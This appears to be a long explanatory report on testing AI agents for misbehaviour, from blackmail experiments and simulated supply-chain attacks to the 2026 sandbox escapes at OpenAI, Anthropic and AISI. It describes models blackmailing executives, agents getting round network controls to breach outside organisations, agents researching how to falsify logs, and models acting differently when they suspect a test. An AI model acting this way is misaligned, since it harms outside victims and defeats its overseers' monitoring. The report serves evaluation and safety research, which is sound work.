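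| Result most likely to mislead | A failure, because the testers may have tried too little | A clean record, because the model may have noticed the test |

Zero Energy therefore provides no evidence about how often Astra would attack a company without being asked to. For the escape scenario, it matters both whether an agent can get out and whether it would, because harm occurs only if the agent actually escapes.

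### Sixteen models and a secret

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn a scenario into a propensity test. The scenario was an insider threat: what if an AI agent with access to a company's email turned against the company?

Anthropic's researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and, in other messages, that he was having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

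The most informative result came from the comparison condition, in which the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. The models were therefore responding to those pressures, and the secret alone wasn't enough to prompt blackmail.

Critics reasonably called the scene contrived, since few office workers discover a damaging secret about the person who is about to replace them and have so few other options. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately limited the model's options and put the important facts unusually close together, which may have made blackmail seem like the expected next step in the story. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic defended the experiments on the grounds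 that they showed what models might do with enough autonomy and an obstacle to their goals, before anyone had seen it happen.

That defence supports the claim that models *can* behave this way without being asked to, but it doesn't make 96% an estimate of how often office agents blackmail people. Anthropic also attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", which the count of blackmail emails doesn't establish by itself. The models wrote out reasons for their actions, but those reasons may leave out what actually led to the actions.

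The researchers also checked whether the models thought the scene was real. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs could explain part of the difference.

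Repeating the blackmail scene with a 2026 model would prove little, because descriptions of it have been public since June 2025 and the model may have learned about it in training. New scenes are better evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by OpenAI, an agent with a browsing task came across a message board that encouraged it to do things such as disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. These tests suggest that newer models misbehave less often, but the next test suggests the opposite.

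### Astra's simulated attacks

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, describes a scenario based on recent incidents in which models did this to real projects. In the simulation, a model works on a cybersecurity exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Nobody asks it to attack anything outside the exercise.

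Astra still carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did it. AISI ran the tests before Astra's release, with the model's cyber classifiers (the filters that normally block such activity) switched off. Other language models simulated all the tools and their responses, so the model couldn't reach any real network or project. The 29.2% therefore measures propensity. It doesn't measure how often the attacks would have worked on real software or got past OpenAI's usual safeguards.

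The result also depends heavily on how the instructions describe the scope. OpenAI published one comparison, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives another from the same evaluation.

| Account | Instructions about scope | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mention of whether internet access was in scope | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| OpenAI | Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
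| Financial Express | Original wording | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Financial Express | Anything not listed is out of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) |

Clearer instructions reduced the rate by a factor of 30 in one comparison and about six in the other. This is good news for customers, who can write clear instructions at no cost. But a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 attacks in a million similar runs. The two rates under clear instructions also differ by more than chance would explain, since the first is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4% and the second with no less than about 2%. Something else about the runs must have differed, so none of these figures is a general rate at which Astra attacks outsiders.

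The use of automated replies makes the result harder to judge. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. The situation is realistic because an unattended agent may well get no useful answer in real life, but some people would also read "use your best judgement" as a yes. AISI could test how much this matters by refusing permission in half the runs.

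OpenAI had run a similar test and got the opposite ranking. It took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut to the answer in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on copies of this test, but Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

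Both tests measure whether a model will go beyond its assignment when it gets stuck. If OpenAI had run only its own test, it might have concluded that Astra had solved the problem, while a reader who saw only AISI's results might conclude that Astra was worse than Sol. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test systems alone without learning to do the same with outside software projects. OpenAI acknowledges that its result of zero provides limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's test is also limited, because it is based on failures that have already happened, and the institute describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent, unsolved problem.

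### What zero failures prove

A clean record leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate, as with the 200 runs of model M in the opening section. The same calculation gives a shortcut for any number of clean runs *n*, where *p* is the highest failure rate they can't rule out at 95% confidence:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could be zero, or it could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

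Ruling out a failure rate above ten in a million uses would take 300,000 runs without a failure. This may be affordable for short conversations, but at $168 a run, the median cost of the newest model's work on Zero Energy, it would cost about $50 million.

The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. And the runs have to resemble real use. For example, 300,000 clean runs with polite suppliers wouldn't show what happens when a supplier is angry.

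### Forecasting rare failures

An average failure rate can also hide prompts that fail every time. Suppose one model has a 0.01% chance of giving dangerous advice whatever the user writes, while another always gives it in response to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest. Both fail equally often on average, but anyone who finds one of the second model's bad prompts can reuse it to get dangerous advice reliably.

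*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst prompts will be once a model has far more users than testers. It uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by running the prompt many times. For a specific piece of text, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the text to appear.

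The method then looks at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. For a prompt with elicitation probability *p*, the researchers calculate a score:

> score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the highest scores from the test and extend it to the much larger number of prompts that users will write.

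An invented example shows why this can be alarming. The quantity −ln *p* is zero when the behaviour is certain and larger when the behaviour is less likely. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, −ln *p* is 10 for the tenth most dangerous prompt and 5 for the most dangerous. It has halved between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%, and if the line continues, it will halve again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

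| Number of prompts | Distance of the worst one | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.625 | 54% |

If the testers had run each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would probably have seen very few failures, or none. With a million prompts, they should expect at least one that causes a failure about half the time.

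The researchers tested their forecasts on behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions. The forecasts could predict the emergence of such behaviours at up to 1,000 times the number of queries used in the test. That is a big improvement on the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit and ignores near misses.

The forecast still depends on users writing the same kinds of prompts as the testers. If criminals start sharing prompts designed to get round the model's training, the forecast no longer applies. The method is also hard to use for long agent tasks, because testers may need hundreds of expensive runs to estimate one elicitation probability. A developer could use it for a chatbot's answers and still have little idea how often an agent will leave its sandbox.

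### One scenario, many conversations

Writing all these prompts and scenes by hand would take too long. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another. A first trial covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

A person begins with a short written scenario, called a seed. For the payments agent, it might be "find out whether the agent will hide a mistaken payment from the finance manager". An auditor model invents the company, writes the agent's instructions and plays both the manager and the bank. It might have the bank report that €9,500 went to the wrong supplier, then have the manager ask how the day went. In another conversation, the manager might be about to go on holiday, or the mistake might be ten times larger. Unlike a fixed list of prompts,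 the auditor can react to the agent's answers. A separate judge model then reads and scores each conversation.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, its tool for examining one chosen behaviour in much more depth. A team that doesn't yet know what might go wrong would start with Petri, then move to Bloom once it has a specific worry, such as hidden payment mistakes.

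The scores need checking because the judge is a language model. In Petri tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that used 362 seeds, three models from different companies scored every conversation, and the testers averaged the results, according to a page titled *Petri*. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk that one will favour a related model, but all three can still be wrong if they miss the same thing.

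A better check is for people to read a random sample of conversations without seeing the scores. Suppose they find that the judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. The testers can then correct the measured rate:

> true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 5% of conversations, the true rate is about (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8%. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 conversations would contain ten failures. The judge would flag eight of them, along with about 200 false alarms, and people would have to read every flagged conversation to find the eight.

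Petri's results wouldn't forecast real use even if the scoring were perfect, because the scenarios are a selection of worrying situations. The results are mainly useful for comparing models and finding behaviour that deserves a closer look. The auditor can also get details wrong. When AISI used a version of Petri to simulate the tools in its supply-chain test, Astra sometimes identified the inaccuracies.

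### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is the biggest threat to all these results. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing the test doesn't show that it will behave well in real use. When Astra came out, Transformer raised this concern about it.

The measurements so far come mostly from models' written reasoning. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. That seems right, and it also applies to the 0.17% rate of falsified data.

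Suppose a model passes 300 runs but mentions the test in half of them. In the worst case, those 150 runs provide no evidence about its behaviour outside tests. By the rule of three, the other 150 rule out only failure rates above 2%, whereas 300 usable runs would rule out rates above 1%. Even the 2% bound is too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing it down.

Awareness can also distort the results in the other direction, because a model may be careless when it thinks nothing is real. AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply-chain finding, since Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the 29.2% would be much less worrying. But models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting against real systems. A model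 that is harmless only when it correctly tells a simulation from reality is unsafe, because it will sometimes get this wrong. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published Astra's safety report.

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Petri's auditor usually has to invent the agent's instructions, tools and code, but a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave it real ones. To measure realism, a judge compared staged conversations with real ones. Anthropic reports that the judge picked the staged conversation as more realistic 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%; a rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The models' rate of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task, didn't change significantly. Perhaps knowing that they are being tested has little effect on that behaviour, or perhaps the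 models could still recognise the more realistic tests. Anthropic has since developed Dish, an add-on for Petri that uses the instructions and supporting software from a model's real deployments.

OpenAI went further and started from real work, using 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. One language model simulated the tools, and another looked for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. These rates are much closer to what an employer might see than the results of a blackmail scene. However, OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and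 a new last turn can't show a problem that builds up over a whole conversation.

The simulated endings won 42.6% of comparisons with the originals, so they were fairly realistic. Astra still showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Astra's better record therefore doesn't seem to depend on the awareness it expressed. Unexpressed awareness is harder to rule out, and OpenAI found Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

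An experiment could avoid part of this problem by changing the model's beliefs instead of reading about them. For the payments agent, the testers could run the fraudulent emails 600 times and, in a random half of the runs, add a note to the inbox saying that the company is testing its software that week. If the agent pays the fraudster in 5% of the runs with the note and 20% of those without it, its behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. Even the 20% may then be too low, because the agent may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the note. Similar rates in both halves would be more reassuring, unless the agent recognised the test in every run. The company can make that less likely by copying the emails from real correspondence. It can also decide in advance that a person will keep approving payments if the two rates differ by more than ten percentage points.

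## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about scenario review

A red-team test is safe only if everything the model does stays inside the test. In 2026, containment failed at OpenAI, at a testing company that several developers hire, and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers had been writing about agents escaping for years, so the incidents give some evidence about whether reviewing a scenario in advance helps.

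### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some based on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model it never planned to release. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and weren't supposed to contact each other, but they all downloaded software from the same internal service.

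According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving each other notes through that service since May. On 8 July they found a new way to leave notes and a way to reach the internet through the service. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

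Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

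OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had an impossible task and had already worked out how to produce the piece of data that counts as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check, so they could apparently have passed by submitting the data.

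The difference affects how to design the next test. If agents are looking for answers, testers can plant a fake answer key and count how many agents take it, but an agent trying to work out how the scorer works might ignore the key. Wijk and colleagues had the written reasoning from about 1,300 runs, which is good evidence, but they left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

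### An open connection at a testing company

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own past tests for similar incidents, and within a day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment, run with a testing company called Irregular, was connected. In one incident, software that Claude had booby-trapped ran on 15 real computers.

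Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic is right that no model escaped containment, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also treats escaping a sandbox and acting out of scope as separate problems. But Anthropic has an interest in that reading, and it doesn't account for everything the models did. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on, while the newest model stopped.

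Models from Meta and OpenAI also got into outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Google later confirmed Gemini had entered three companies in May during another Irregular test. He reports that the model guessed passwords in one case.

Whether these count as four or five separate failures depends on the question. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces several of its customers' disclosures to one exercise, whose invented company turned out to share its name with a real web domain. That exercise is one case if the question is how often testers leave a connection open. But each developer's model is a separate case when asking how many developers' models will attack a real company if they can reach one.

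### What the earlier reviews left out

Several reviews from before July 2026 came close to describing these events. In the 2023 study, concerned and sceptical forecasters predicted whether testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, so a break-in at another company wouldn't have counted. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, a single agent acted against its own employer. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks all started with a human attacker, and Barrett and colleagues wrote hazard-analysis prompts but left groups of agents for later work.

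METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came closest to identifying the motive. It found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary. A team that had combined these documents would have had most of the sequence of events, in which agents with a very hard task start to cheat, find each other and attack someone outside.

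The remaining part of the scenario was how the agents would get out. OpenAI had considered this and built its network controls partly to stop unauthorised outbound connections. On 9 July the controls blocked one agent's first attempt to go online, but the agent then found a way round them. OpenAI still relied on the controls after there was evidence that agents could get past them, so the failure wasn't simply a lack of imagination.

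### A question that takes minutes to answer

The assumption that a test environment is cut off from the internet can be written as a question with a yes-or-no answer:

> On the morning of the test, can a tester inside the environment load a page from an outside server using only the tools and passwords the agents will have?

In the exercises Anthropic describes, the answer would have been yes. The check takes a few minutes and requires no AI expertise, and Anthropic agrees that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

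At OpenAI the same check would probably have given false reassurance. The agents had no direct connection, and in July they got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. A better question there was about the past:

> Since 1 May, has any agent in our tests or training runs reached a machine outside its permitted list?

OpenAI could have answered yes by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal team had seen agents making forbidden connections. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the download service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents knocked out the service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again through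 a different flaw.

It was also worth checking whether the tasks could be solved. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Removing the 198 would have made the test a worse measure of the best models, which might one day solve some of them. But OpenAI could have run them separately, with closer monitoring.

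### Hindsight

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That is fair, but the signs are easier to pick out in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity. To judge the decision of 27 June, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The risk of a false alarm is a much weaker excuse for 5 July, when staff had already found an administrator-level break-in.

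One of the outside investigators, who studies such attacks for a living, called this one "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Reviewed scenarios that didn't happen should count too. RAND's players spent seven games on a Chinese campaign against American AI infrastructure, and Righetti modelled an epidemic that a small group starts with AI's help. Neither had happened by December 2026, as far as is publicly known. Anyone who lists enough disasters will eventually list a real one, so a single near-hit is weak evidence of the reviewers' foresight. The misses are also weak evidence against it, since Righetti's model made an epidemic unlikely in any one year and RAND never claimed that its attack was likely. Successful reviews are even harder to count, because there is no incident to report when an agent stays in a well-sealed sandbox.

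A prediction needs a date and a probability to be scored fairly. Dario Amodei's warning in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet at least has a date. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes him as saying that a swarm could be capable of this in six to twelve months, so nobody can grade the warning before the autumn of 2027. The same article shows how people can wrongly count a prediction as correct. After a series of technology outages in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, but investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

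### 122 runs on the open internet

AISI's own incident came a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

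Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula when counts are small, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 4.5% to 14.4%. But this is for the average across models, and individual models differ widely.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
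|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.

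AISI says it was running a routine evaluation to compare an existing simulated network with a new one, not quickly testing whether other models would do what OpenAI's had done, as the dates might suggest. The runs therefore don't show how fast AISI can turn a new scenario into a test. If anything, AISI responded slowly, since agents still had open internet access four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and says it didn't reassess it quickly enough as the models improved.

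Anthropic's search is better evidence of how quickly a company can check its own models after someone else's incident. Anthropic had its first answers three days after the disclosure because the runs it searched already existed. OpenAI took longer because it had to build a new test, which was ready by 26 August. The test measures how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary results, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model had the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's coding product.

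### When the test does the damage

The AISI runs also show that measuring this on the live internet puts bystanders at risk in a way no ethics committee would approve in a medical trial. To estimate the 8.2% rate to within two percentage points, the institute would need about 720 runs, and in about 59 of them an agent would probably act against real people or organisations.

Testers can instead simulate the outside world, as AISI did in its later supply-chain test. The results are harder to interpret if the model suspects a simulation, but nobody outside can get hurt, so simulation seems the better choice for tests that need hundreds of runs. If testers need a live connection, they can limit it to a short list of sites and have someone watch the run in real time. AISI discovered its problem through general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned actions.

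OpenAI named impossible tasks as a cause of the Hugging Face breach, but almost two months later another tester gave agents the same kind of task. In October a research company called Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. According to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary on andreyex.ru, about 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark they had been asked about, on 20 October. Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours. When the experimenters moved the agents to a local copy of the site, some noticed the switch and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

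### Feeding incidents back

Incidents can replace some of the guesses in a risk model, provided that somebody also records how many runs ended without one. The rates so far look wildly inconsistent. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high. Both can be correct. AISI opened the connection in every run and counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only break-ins that succeeded, across many different tests. It helps to split the rate into steps:

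> attacks on outsiders = runs × share with an open connection × share of those in which the agent attacks

Suppose a developer makes 100,000 runs a year and 1% of them have an unnoticed connection. If agents attack in 8.2% of those, the developer should expect 82 attacks a year. A check that finds nine out of ten open connections would cut that to about eight. The 8.2% comes from a single hard exercise and could be far too high for ordinary tasks, but the check would reduce attacks by the same proportion whatever the true figure is.

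The data should also include near misses. The forbidden connections of 26 May harmed nobody, as far as OpenAI knows, but they were the most useful warning of the year. Public registers are less helpful for tracking near misses, because they depend on what companies disclose and how an editor groups the cases. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), for example, covers the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in a single entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. Counts will also lag behind events. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April but became public on 30 July, so the illustrative question about break-ins allowed three extra months for confirmation.

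Incidents should also add scenarios to the list, and one of these affects nearly every test in which a log decides the result. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false output, all of it apparently small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports came out on the same day, and they may be describing different logs. A developer doesn't have to wait for them to agree:

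> If testers ask an agent to alter the log they use to count escapes, will it manage to change any line in 200 runs?

A yes would mean moving the log to a machine that the agent can't reach, and treating earlier clean results with some suspicion.

Finally, an incident is a reason to ask old questions again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outside investigators to establish after each incident, including whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts first. Its own August investigation covered those facts, but the agreed scope excluded the points that matter most for the next estimate, namely the fixes and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

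A check that an environment is sealed can quickly go out of date. Irregular now plans to recheck its exercises before every run, because anyone can register a website with the name of an invented company. The repairs OpenAI made in early July held for about a day. Before restarting, staff could have had a closely watched agent spend a few days trying to escape the repaired environment, with only a dummy server outside it.

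## Tying answers to decisions

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call team had to decide during a hacking test whether the agents' message board was a reason to stop the test. Such decisions are easier to make before a test begins, when nobody yet knows which answer will be inconvenient.

A safety question is finished only when someone has written down what each answer will lead to. Suppose a developer learns a week before a launch that its agent attacked outsiders in 12 of 7,500 simulated runs. The head of product points out that the test's tasks were impossible, and that customers rarely set impossible tasks. She may be right, but she probably wouldn't have raised this if the agent had attacked no one. If the company has to agree on the consequences before running the test, people look for flaws in it without knowing whom those flaws will help.

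An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, the developer will take a certain step before going further. Many developers organise these promises into risk tiers, which are the levels at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop.

### One complete chain

Suppose the developer of model M must decide whether to give customers' agents open internet access on 1 March 2027. A complete chain might look like this:

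| Link | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A customer gives M a task it can't finish, and M breaks into another company's computers to look for help |
| Indicator | The number of simulated runs in which M, given an impossible task, attacks a machine outside its permitted list |
| Threshold | One attack in 7,500 runs, finished by 19 February; a second threshold at 75 attacks |
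| Action | No attacks: open access. 1 to 74 attacks, or unfinished runs: access to a fixed list of websites only. 75 or more: no launch |
| Responsible person | The head of security, who can delay the launch without asking the head of product |

The number of runs depends on the risk the developer will accept, here one attack per 1,000 such tasks. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs would rule out a higher rate. But M may recognise half of the runs as tests, and the automated judge catches only 80% of attacks, so the developer needs 3,000/(0.5 × 0.8), or 7,500 runs. The extra 4,500 are a safety margin for the ways the test could make M look safer than it is.

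After a single attack, the developer could no longer rule out, at the chosen confidence, that M's true rate is too high, though the attack wouldn't show that it is. The chain attaches the same consequence to this doubt as to an unfinished test. Otherwise, a test that ran late would have the same effect as one that found no attacks.

Deciding everything in advance has a drawback, because people sometimes learn during a test that the test was wrong. The developer can allow for this by letting the chief executive overrule the head of security by giving written reasons before the launch.

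### The EU's version

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI contains most of this chain. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's mandatory obligations. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

| Step | What the developer commits to do |
|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | List the large-scale risks the model could pose, drawing on incidents and near misses |
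| Write scenarios (2.2) | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk |
| Evaluate (3.2) | Test what the model can do and tends to do, including tests with no fixed question |
| Model the risk (3.3) | Build on the scenarios to work out how harm could come about |
| Estimate (3.4) | Give the probability and severity of the harm |
| Compare with tiers (4.1) | Define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and apply a safety margin |
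| Decide (4.2) | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable; if not, restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again |

Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. They must use tiers for these four risks but may use another kind of criterion for others. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, which is a forecasting question with a clear use.

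The code also covers who is responsible for managing the risks. One way to comply is to assign an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products to monitor them. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold, which is close to writing the next safety question in advance.

The weakest part is Measure 2.2, a single sentence that lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk might materialise, which doesn't help anyone judge whether a scenario is good. A developer could apparently decide that one paragraph about a lone amateur hacker is appropriate.

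The choice of scenario matters because later steps depend on it. For example, testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario could. If the scenario includes only an amateur attacker, testers can stop early, and the model may be placed in a lower tier. A minimum standard could require each scenario to state who acts, with what resources, through which steps and with what harm, and to include the most capable attacker the developer considers plausible.

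The estimate can also be too vague to check later, since a developer may give it as a word such as "moderate". The developer's full report can also arrive too late. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, gets it by launch, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report and the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. Officials can still demand changes to a closed model at that point, but it is too late if the developer has published the weights.

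### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

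The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

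In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Penalties could take much longer. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total. A fine in 2031 might deter other developers, but it would come too late to affect a release in 2026.

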